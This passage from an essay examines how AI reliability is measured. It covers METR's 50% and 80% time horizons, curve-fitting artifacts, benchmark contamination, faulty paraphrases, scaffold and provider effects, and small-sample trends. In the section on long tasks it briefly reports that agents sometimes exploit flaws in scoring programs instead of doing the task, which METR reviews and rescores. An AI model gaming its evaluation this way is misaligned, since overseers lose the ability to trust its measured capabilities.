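| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Apr 2026 | corrected | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.19 |

Every ratio is below Ord's 0.32, but the failure rate could still be constant on each individual task, because tasks of the same length can have different rates. For example, an agent might have a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its overall 80% horizon would be about 20 minutes and its 50% horizon about 1 hour 37 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. GPT-5 always solved some tasks and always failed others, which suggests that tasks of similar length do differ this much in difficulty.

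The ratio shows no steady trend over the whole period. It was about the same for GPT-4o and o1, which is a reasoning model. Although o1's 80% horizon was about six times as long as GPT-4o's, its success rate fell in much the same way as GPT-4o's when tasks got longer. Because these are two separate models, reasoning may not account for all of the gain.

### Whether the two horizons double at the same rate

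In the 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew about 53-fold, doubling every 3.1 months, and the 80% horizon grew about 44-fold, doubling every 3.3 months. METR likewise describes the two trends as very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends.

For part of this period, however, the 50% horizon seemed to grow while the 80% horizon did not. On the old set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that the 80% horizon was about the same as for older models. GPT-5 also had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on that set, but its 50% horizon was less than half that of Claude Opus 4.5.

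On the current set, with the original fit, the 50% horizon grew about sevenfold between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every three and a half months. The 80% horizon grew 2.6-fold and took about seven months to double. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, disagreed about the cause. One thought gains from reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, had begun to slow. Another suspected that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, and a third said some of METR's staff thought so too.

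The next results are more consistent with noise, or at least don't support a lasting separation. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview, both measured with the corrected fit, the 80% horizon grew 2.7-fold in two months, as much as in the previous ten months. The growth in the 50% horizon is unknown because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the true 50% horizon for Mythos is 32 hours, its ratio of 80% to 50% horizon is 0.10, the same as for Claude Opus 4.6.

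Models can also rank differently on the two horizons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% horizon was half that of Claude Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon was 20 minutes longer. Someone choosing a model for hour-long jobs would prefer Gemini on these figures, if the difference at 80% is real.

### How much of the ratio comes from the fit

METR's (2026) *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* explains that the method used before the March correction penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. This lowered the 80% horizons of all models and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest, so for the strongest models both errors reduced the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. The correction raised this ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.07 to 0.10. A higher ratio in a "corrected" row of the table than in an "original" row may therefore reflect the change in method rather than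 an improvement in the models.

A few failures on very easy tasks can have a larger effect. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far shorter than a model's horizon, so when a model fails some of them, the fit can account for those failures only by making the whole curve shallower. METR refitted the results for Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. These changes would raise the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon to at least 0.22.

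Errors in the recorded task times can also shorten 80% horizons. If some tasks recorded as taking 30 minutes really take two hours, models will fail more often on tasks with that recorded time. METR estimates that 80% of individual people's times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. When METR tried to remove this noise statistically, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon became 7 hours 38 minutes and its 80% horizon 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17. METR warns that these adjusted figures are very uncertain.

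METR also tested how well different curves predicted a model's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, and curves with the same slope for every model did best. Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 26 models, where a shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope makes the ratio between the two horizons the same for every model, and that ratio is about 0.19 in METR's adjusted horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 under this method. The differences between the ratios in the table may therefore be mostly noise, and a constant ratio of about 0.2 describes the data at least as well.

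The ratio between a model's 50% and 80% horizons may not be constant. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks which take two minutes. The 80% horizons of o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 all fall within this range, where a slight gain in ability can make a horizon much longer. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily again. A model's ratio can therefore change as its horizons enter or leave the flat range, even if its relative performance on easy and hard tasks stays the same.

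### Too few long tasks

The current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the original set had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, the range where leading models improved during 2025.

With so few tasks, a handful can change the result. Most of METR's tasks are private, and when METR left out the public ones, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from five machine-learning research problems on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives METR's confidence interval for this model as 5 to 66 hours.

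Cheating also makes time horizons uncertain. Agents sometimes exploit a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, and METR's staff review suspicious runs and rescore them. A model's horizon is longer if these runs count as successes than if they count as failures. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR gave three figures, depending on how it scored cheating. One of them was 11 hours 18 minutes. METR did not consider any of the three robust.

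METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

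### Forecasts and results on real work

Some forecasters extend METR's trend to predict when AI systems will complete projects that take people months or years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compared such forecasts with records from inside AI companies. He found that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research work grew much more slowly than predicted by an extrapolation of METR's chart or by *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress.

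OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for its coding agents on real tasks. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both October rates are below 50%, although these tasks are much shorter than METR's 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6.

A rough calculation from these four figures supports Naam's point about the 80% horizon. If we take the geometric midpoint of each range (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the two March figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, so the 50% horizon would have more than doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

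Two points are very little to fit a curve to, though, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. Success also varied widely by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models, so a different mix of tasks could change both horizons.

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a program can check, so the lower success rates on real work are consistent with its measurements. METR itself found that agents did worse on messier tasks. The discrepancy is a bigger problem for forecasts that treat a horizon on these tasks as a horizon on work in general. METR (2026) warned that people often overstate the precision of time horizons and draw conclusions from them that the evidence does not fully support.

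### What a 50% threshold says about dependable work

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on 50% success "does not address reliable performance". Many commentators had concluded that Mythos was too capable for the test to measure. Marcus replied that this was true only at 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. Mythos's 80% horizon supports this, since it is about three hours and many of the tasks are longer.

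A longer 50% horizon also implies fewer failures on any task of a fixed length, so his claim that the 50% graph gives no information about reliability goes too far. With the shared slope of about 0.84 calculated above, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour would succeed on 82% of ten-minute tasks, and a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 97%. Failures would fall from 18% to 3%, a large gain for anyone who delegates such tasks.

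This inference depends on the curve, and the curve is least trustworthy on short tasks, where models fail more often than it predicts. METR tried capping the predicted success rate at 99.5%, partly because people also fail 0.5% to 1% of trivial tasks. Neither the 50% horizon nor the 80% horizon can establish a success rate of 99% or 99.9%, so anyone who needs one that high has to measure it on many short tasks.

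Nathan Witkin thinks in *Against the METR graph* that even the 80% figures lead to too much confidence, because the tasks are unrealistic. Few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involve other agents. An agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length can still be useful to a programmer who can easily discard failed attempts, but an airline has little reason to trust it with a customer's booking.

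## What distorts a reliability trend

When METR corrected its fitting method, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon rose from 63 to 70 minutes. Other measures of reliability can also change for reasons unrelated to the models, and several of these reasons shift the results for a whole series of releases in the same direction.

### Questions that models have already seen

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or close copies of them. Such a model may recall the answer to a question in its published wording but miss a paraphrase of it. It will then look sensitive to wording, even if phrasing doesn't affect its accuracy on new questions.

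Copies of a benchmark spread across the web as it ages, so a model trained in 2026 is more likely to have trained on a test from 2020 than a model trained in 2021. This makes newer models look worse on paraphrase consistency, because memorization helps them more on the original wording than on paraphrases. It can also make them look better on run-to-run consistency, because a memorized answer tends to stay the same across runs.

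In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the centre of the scores on the variants. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation.

The figure of 21 out of 25 is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those were slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would do better on them, contaminated or not. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the variants are harder in one respect, because they contain larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that lets each problem have its own difficulty, and only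 eight showed a significant change. The larger numbers accounted for half of these cases. The retest weakens the case for contamination but doesn't refute it, because 100 templates are too few to rule out a modest effect in the other 12 models.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched the web for copies of 513 MMLU questions, nine from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the search results contained more than 30% of its eight-word sequences and the text of the correct answer. They flagged 13.8% of the questions. The search shows that copies exist online, but not that any particular model trained on them.

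GPT-4o then rewrote 100 other MMLU questions in two ways. One version was a plain paraphrase, and the other, the indirect version, replaced the main names with descriptions. Six models averaged 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. The study's headline loss of 7.0 points is for the indirect versions, which also require a model to work out what each description refers to. Paraphrasing alone lowered the average by 5.1 points. The paper's breakdown by subject gives an average loss of 11.5 points for the indirect versions because it starts from a higher score on the originals.

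The study only loosely links these losses to contamination. The rewritten questions were not among the 513 that Reddy M and Karmakar had searched for, so the two experiments could be compared only by subject. Scores fell most in law and moral scenarios, by 19.8 points each, yet neither is among the 15 subjects with the most flagged questions. The paper instead pairs them with accounting and philosophy. Its results are reasonable evidence that rewording lowers scores, but they don't show how much of the loss comes from memorized questions.

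A larger experiment also found lower scores when questions were reworded, but the ranking of models changed little. For *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, with five paraphrases of each. On MMLU, 28 of the models scored higher on the original wording than they typically did on a mix of wordings, and one scored lower. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores (Kendall's tau) was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least 95% of pairs of models kept their order.

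That stability is reassuring when comparing accuracy across a wide range of models. The 34 models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points seldom changed their order. Leading models often differ by only a point or two and could more easily swap places. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) also cites earlier findings that rankings shift with the format of the prompt. A stable ranking by accuracy is weak evidence that a ranking by consistency would be stable too.

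If contamination caused the losses, they should be more common on older benchmarks. Lunardi and colleagues found a correlation in that direction (−0.33), but with only six benchmarks it was far from statistically significant. A more direct check is to write new questions in the same style after the models' training has ended, then paraphrase the old and new questions in the same way. If paraphrasing lowers a model's score by seven points on the old questions and four on the new ones, contamination can explain about three points of the loss. The other four must come from real sensitivity to wording or from faults in the paraphrases.

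### Paraphrases that change the question

Faulty paraphrases tend to hide progress because they cause a larger share of the mismatches when a model makes few mistakes of its own. In Faghih and colleagues' study, these paraphrases seemed to cause about a third of the mismatches in the best models and few of those in the weakest.

Lunardi and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to preserve the meaning of each question, but two of their other instructions could change it. One was to avoid negations, although some multiple-choice questions ask which option is *not* true. The other was to complete any sentence fragment in a natural way. HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, asks models to choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage, so a paraphrase that finishes the sentence could give away the answer or contradict it. As evidence of quality, they report that models averaged 54% on both the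 first and the fifth paraphrase. This shows that neither was unusually bad, but the averages would also match if both had changed the meaning equally. They plan to have people check the paraphrases.

A model may also have an advantage on paraphrases it wrote itself. Reddy M and Karmakar used GPT-4o to paraphrase the questions. GPT-4o then scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, while the other five models scored 7.9 points lower on average. GPT-4o may have reworded each question to fit its own interpretation. With about 100 questions, though, some of its gain could be chance, and any advantage did not extend to GPT-4o mini, from the same developer, which scored 6.0 points lower.

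This bias could distort a trend because researchers often use the same model to write paraphrases for years. Rabanser and colleagues used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, to reword tasks for models released as late as May 2026. If models do better on paraphrases written by a model of their own family and generation, this set-up makes OpenAI's older models look more reliable than they are and progress look slower. In Faghih and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, helped to screen them and was one of the models tested. Researchers could detect the bias by having models from two developers write separate sets of paraphrases and checking whether each developer's models do better on the set written by their own family.

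### Nearly solved and nearly impossible benchmarks

*A benchmark is a sensor* likens a benchmark to an instrument that works only within a certain range. When every task is too easy or too hard, the scores cannot distinguish between models. Consistency measures are even more misleading in these cases, because a model that passes or fails almost every task looks consistent.

Suppose an older and a newer model each take an easy test and a hard one, attempting every question twice. The last column of the table shows how often only one of the two attempts succeeds, which is 2p(1 − p) if the chance of success, p, is the same for every question in a test.

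| Test | Model | Chance of success | Attempts that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Older | 80% | 32% |
| Easy | Newer | 98% | 4% |
| Hard | Older | 5% | 10% |
| Hard | Newer | 35% | 46% |

The newer model is eight times as steady as the older one on the easy test, but nearly five times less steady on the hard test. Researchers can check whether a trend merely reflects test difficulty by running the same models on tests of different difficulty or by using a chance-corrected score.

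Rabanser and colleagues cap an agent's robustness, the share of its normal accuracy that it keeps, at 1, which creates another kind of ceiling. Random variation can lower a robust agent's score but cannot raise it above 1, and it lowers the score more for less accurate agents.

Two agents that are completely unaffected by the disturbance can still get different robustness scores. Suppose one has an accuracy of 20% and the other 80%, and each attempts each of 26 tasks five times in normal conditions and five times in disturbed ones. If all attempts are independent, the expected scores are about 0.91 and 0.98. This makes the more accurate agent, which will usually be the newer one, look more robust. Publishing the uncapped scores would remove most of this difference.

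### Software, tools and providers

A benchmark score also depends on the software used to run the benchmark and on the company whose servers run the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four widely used programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The programs use differently worded prompts, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. With these prompts and temperatures, Epoch AI got average scores between 74% and 80% for gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI.

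The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported this range as an effect of the configuration. Epoch AI says the differences were not statistically significant, and it saw similar variation when it repeated the test using a single program. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, so a six-point range among several results is not unusual.

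Switching an agent's scaffold had a larger effect, changing scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open reasoning model. Epoch AI found that weaker models are especially sensitive to the scaffold. A scaffold that helps weaker models most will make progress across a series of models look slower, while one that suits only the strongest models will exaggerate their lead.

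Rabanser and colleagues used the same scaffold for every model within each benchmark, but the interface used to reach a model can still favour some models over others. They reached OpenAI's models through Chat Completions, an older interface. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified with its newer one. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

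For open models, the largest source of variation was the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it. According to The Decoder's description of Epoch AI's chart, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers rejected requests when busy, cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, which it does not normally do for its published scores.

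Faults in a provider's service, such as lost requests, lower the all-correct rate more than accuracy. If a model always answers correctly but its provider loses 2% of requests at random, its accuracy is 98%, but its all-correct rate is 90% over five runs and 85% over eight. These failures affect a customer as much as the model's own errors do, but they are unrelated to the model's training, size or reasoning.

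Epoch AI found that providers served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Researchers who test open models soon after release may therefore conclude that new models are less reliable, then see an improvement a few months later even though the model itself has not changed. To guard against this, they can log server errors separately from wrong answers and repeat part of the test through the developer's own service.

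### Answers that the scoring program cannot read

A scoring program may fail to recognize a correct answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee showed this in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested five small open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Their program read the first character of each response and expected a letter from A to D. When they asked the models to think step by step, the responses began with words such as "The" or "Looking", and average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

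The models had not become worse at science. Karmakar and Chatterjee recovered 93.8% of the loss by searching the same responses for phrases such as "Final answer: B". They recovered all of it by adding "Final answer:" to the end of each response and making the model complete it with one of the four letters.

The same kind of error may explain another of their results. They measured sensitivity to prompts as the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over four versions of the instructions, none of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative, the gap was 92 points for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and at most 50 points for the other nine models. But the program allowed only 32 tokens for an answer, and a reasoning model can easily use that many before it answers. The 92-point gap may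 therefore largely reflect which prompts led the model to skip its reasoning.

In Reddy M and Karmakar's study, DeepSeek-R1, the large model that the distilled one learned from, scored a strangely low 29.2% on the original MMLU questions, compared with 67.7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. In another experiment, the models had to restore a missing word from a question. The other five gave the exact word 50% to 62% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 never did. When the models had to restore a missing wrong answer, however, DeepSeek-R1's text overlapped with the original more often than any other model's.

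Reddy M and Karmakar conclude that DeepSeek-R1 had memorized the questions' content but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that their program compared the model's whole chain of reasoning with a short answer. The whole chain would never exactly match a single word, but it would often contain most of the words of a missing option. Only the raw responses could show which explanation is right.

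These failures make reasoning models look worse. They also make recent releases look worse, because developers introduced reasoning models only recently. But a format problem can also make a model look more consistent than it is. In Lunardi and colleagues' results, six small models average 24%, and their scores differ by no more than one point on any of the six benchmarks. Probably either the models chose the same option number nearly every time, or the program recorded the same number almost regardless of what they wrote. A slightly later version of one of these models, gemma-7b-it, averaged 59%.

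A model that gets the same option number for every question has perfect paraphrase consistency. Such models probably contributed to the study's finding that, among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the less accurate ones were more consistent (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79). To catch both kinds of error, researchers can store the full responses, score them by two different methods and count unreadable answers separately.

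### Sampling that researchers cannot switch off

Rabanser and colleagues could set the temperature to zero only for non-reasoning models, so random sampling may have added variation only to the reasoning models' results. This would make reasoning look less helpful for run-to-run consistency than it is. It would also flatten the trend over time, because more of the recent models are reasoning models.

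In Dong and colleagues' repeated-prompt tests, sampling at temperature 1 lowered the all-correct rate by roughly 6 points for Llama-3.3 70B and roughly 17 points for the much smaller Qwen3-8B, assuming that ten runs at temperature zero would have given nearly the same result each time.

Lunardi and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked ordinary models to reason. They generated five chains of reasoning per question and took the majority answer. Accuracy typically rose by less than 3%, while consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7%. But generating five different chains requires some random sampling, whereas their main test always took the most probable answer. The lower consistency could therefore come from the sampling, the reasoning or both.

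If a provider doesn't let researchers set a reasoning model's temperature to zero, they can raise the temperature of the other models to match. Running those other models at both temperatures would show how much of the difference in reliability comes from sampling.

### Release date, size and reasoning in the same 15 models

Newer models differ from older ones in several ways at once, which would be a problem even if measurements were perfect. The 15 entries in Rabanser and colleagues' study show how far these differences overlap. The study classifies each one as either efficient, frontier or reasoning.

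| Release | Efficient | Frontier | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March to October 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4 Turbo | none |
| December 2024 to May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 (medium), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 |

None of the four earliest models is a reasoning model, but six of the 11 later models are. Three of the four earliest are efficient models, which are probably small, compared with two of the 11 later ones. A reliability trend fitted to release dates therefore partly reflects differences in reasoning and, probably, size.

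Such a line can rise even if nothing improves with time. Suppose reasoning adds 0.05 to a model's reliability score, being an efficient model subtracts 0.05, and release date makes no difference. The other 11 models would then average 0.056 more than the first four, a substantial apparent gain when the 15 overall scores range only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The usual remedy is a regression that estimates the effect of each of the three factors while holding the other two constant, but the study has too little data for that. It gives no parameter counts because the developers have not published them. Its categories are a poor substitute because reasoning models are not also categorized by size, and nearly all of them come from their developers' larger product lines. With no small reasoning models in the list, a regression can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of size. It also can't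 estimate how reasoning would have affected a model from early 2024.

The categories are also debatable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash as a model that can reason before answering, but the study lists it as efficient. With only 15 models, moving one to another category can noticeably change an estimate.

Comparisons within a product line avoid some of these problems. The list contains five pairs in which both models share a developer and category: Claude 3 and 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 and 3.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, and GPT-5.2 and 5.5. If reliability rose in all five, a shift towards larger or reasoning models would be a less likely explanation for the increase, although developers may change a model's size between versions.

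### Slopes based on a few models

Having fewer models makes a trend estimate less precise, too. The uncertainty of a fitted slope also depends on how far the models scatter around the line and how widely their dates are spread. If the 15 models' reliability scores scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope would have a margin of error of about 0.04 a year. A measured rise of 0.03 a year would then be compatible with anything from a fall of 0.01 to a rise of 0.07. Halving the margin would take about 60 models over the same period.

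Running each task more times makes each model's score more precise, but it does not remove the scatter around the trend. Most of that scatter may come from real differences between models released at around the same time.

The oldest and newest models affect the slope of the trend line most. If Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest, had scored 0.10 higher, the slope would be about 0.016 a year lower. Researchers can test for this by refitting the line with each model left out in turn.

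The calculation also assumes that the models are independent draws from a larger population. But researchers choose models that are well known, affordable and still available. All 15 models here come from three companies, and successive models from one company probably share data and methods. If they also share strengths and weaknesses, they provide less information than 15 unrelated models would, and the true margin is wider.

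A small sample can also hide a real relationship. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared parameter count with sensitivity to prompts in ten models with between 1.0 and 7.6 billion parameters. The correlations ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and none was significant. The correlation on SST-2 was 0.26, but with ten models the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.8. Larger models could therefore be much more sensitive to prompts or moderately less so. Leaving out DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose score may reflect the 32-token limit, lowers the correlation to about 0.12. The results support Karmakar and Chatterjee's advice not to use parameter count as a stand-in for robustness among small models, but they cannot establish that size makes no difference.
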